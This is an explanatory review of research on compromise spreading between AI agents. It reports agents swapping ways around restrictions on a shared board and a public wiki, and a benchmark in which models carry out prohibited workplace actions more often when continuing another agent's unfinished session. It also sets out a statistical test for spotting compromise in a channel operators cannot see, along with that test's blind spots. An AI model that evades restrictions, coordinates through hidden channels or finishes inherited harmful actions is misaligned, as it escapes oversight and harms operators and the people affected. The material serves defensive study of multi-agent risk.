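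It isn't clear how so many agents came to use the same board. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents might have had another hidden channel, received common instructions, or found the board independently. The explanation matters for defence because closing the board would leave any hidden channel open, and agents that had found the board independently could probably find a replacement.

Researchers found about 18,000 posts on a public wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. An agent operator doesn't control a public website, so it can't filter the site and can only limit what its agents read and write there. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that, as agents interact across organisations and on the open internet, effective controls depend increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure.

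### When an agent inherits another's work

A path between agents is dangerous only if the receiver acts on what arrives. Wu and colleagues tested this with *RogueHandoff-20*, a set of 20 simulated workplace tasks such as releasing software, handling refunds and processing medical data. In each task, an agent could inspect the situation, take a prohibited action or fix the problem safely. A protected log recorded the agent's actions, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what it wrote.

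The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent received a legitimate request. In the second, it received a harmful request directly. In the third, it inherited an unfinished session and was told only to continue. In that session, another model had received the same harmful request, inspected the situation and chosen the prohibited action, but had not yet carried it out. The researchers produced these sessions with a modified version of Qwen-27B that rarely refused harmful requests.

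| Model | Legitimate request | Direct harmful request | Inherited session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the agent carried out the prohibited action. All four models did so more often after inheriting the work than after a direct request. A significance test on the paired tasks gives reasonable support for the difference with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (p = 0.004) and GLM-5.3 (p = 0.016), and weaker support with GLM-5.3-Flash (p = 0.07). Qwen3.8-27B's rate after a direct request was already so high that it could not rise much.

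Two other setups presented the pending action as plain text because their providers didn't accept an unfinished tool call. With another DeepSeek setup, harm rose from 60% after a direct request to 100% after an inherited session. With a third-party service labelled GPT-5.5, it rose from 21% to 53%.

The pending action seems especially important. When the researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash only part of the inherited session, it caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases that included a complete tool call and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm with partial sessions, but it never completed a task safely. It timed out or left the task unresolved, and the researchers warn against treating this as recovery.

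These results suggest that operators who test agents only with harmful requests will underestimate the risk from a channel through which agents hand over unfinished work. Wu and colleagues propose that the receiving agent should recheck each consequential action against its own permissions, but they haven't tested this defence.

Low harm in normal use doesn't rule out an outbreak, because a large population has many chances to produce a first case. If an agent goes wrong by itself once in 1,000 decisions, and decisions are independent, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 decisions is 63%. Whether the harm then spreads depends on R. If the harm rates after inheritance equalled the probability of adoption, and every affected agent passed on its unsafe work, 1.1 to 2.5 handoffs per agent would reach the threshold. This isn't an estimate of R, because the study didn't measure how often agents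 hand over work or whether affected agents pass the harm on.

The study has several other limits, most of which the researchers state themselves:

- They ran each task only once per condition. Zero harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%.
- The inherited sessions all came from one modified model, whose modification the researchers didn't verify, and may not resemble what agents naturally pass to one another.
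- The comparison changes several things together, including the source of the request, the agent's position in the task and the pending action, so it can't show how much each contributes.
- The audit and the benchmark are separate tests, and neither observed a complete outbreak.

### Inferring compromise in an unwatched channel

An operator who can't see one channel may be able to infer its state from another. Hernàndez Tey and Cozzo propose a test for the per-channel model. The test relies on cases developing differently over time in the two layers when spread is localised.

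The test uses the lag-one autocorrelation, which measures how strongly a copy's state in one time step is related to its state in the next. Let q be the probability that a copy receives no compromise from its neighbours in a step, and μ the probability of recovery per step. In this model, a copy that recovers can be compromised again in the same step. A compromised copy is therefore compromised in the next step with probability 1 − μq, and a clean one with probability 1 − q. The autocorrelation is the difference between these two probabilities:

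(1 − μq) − (1 − q) = q(1 − μ)

In the weaker layer, few neighbours are compromised, so q is close to 1 and the autocorrelation stays near 1 − μ. In the dominant layer, neighbours are more likely to compromise a copy as transmission rises, so q and the autocorrelation both fall.

Their main example again has 30 links per agent in the dominant layer and 10 in the weaker one. Taking these as messages and tools, with μ = 0.5 and very weak coupling (ε = 0.01), their mean-field equations give:

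| β/μ | Messages | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The tool value starts to fall once β/μ passes 0.1, the tool layer's own threshold. Hernàndez Tey and Cozzo found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 nodes per layer. They ran each simulation for 40,000 steps and discarded the first half so that the results described the steady state. Whenever an outbreak was about to die out by chance, they restarted it from an earlier active state. Layers with random links gave the same overall pattern.

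An operator who could see only the tool channel might therefore suspect an outbreak elsewhere if a few tool copies kept being compromised and their autocorrelation stayed near 1 − μ. But an outside attacker who repeatedly planted harmful content would also produce scattered cases that don't spread much, and a single layer close to its own threshold has the same autocorrelation.

Collecting enough data could also take a long time. At β/μ = 0.05 in the example, only about 0.04% of tool copies are compromised at any moment, or fewer than one copy among 1,000 agents. Estimating the autocorrelation to within about 0.05 requires around 400 observations of a compromised copy, or roughly 900 time steps. The operator would also need to know μ and detect compromise reliably.

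The method becomes less reliable as coupling between the channels grows. At ε = 1, the weaker layer's autocorrelation can start falling before that layer can sustain compromise alone. At ε = 25, the two layers become active together and both autocorrelations fall, so they no longer show which layer is dominant. The mean-field formula also loses accuracy because each copy's state depends strongly on its counterpart in the other layer. When μ is close to 1, updating all nodes at the same time creates patterns that the formula doesn't predict. When there is no compromise, the autocorrelation is undefined.

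Hernàndez Tey and Cozzo studied the method only in theory and simulation, and their paper reports no trial on language-model agents. The method probably wouldn't help with agents that load the same memory in every session, because these agents have no separate state in each channel to compare.
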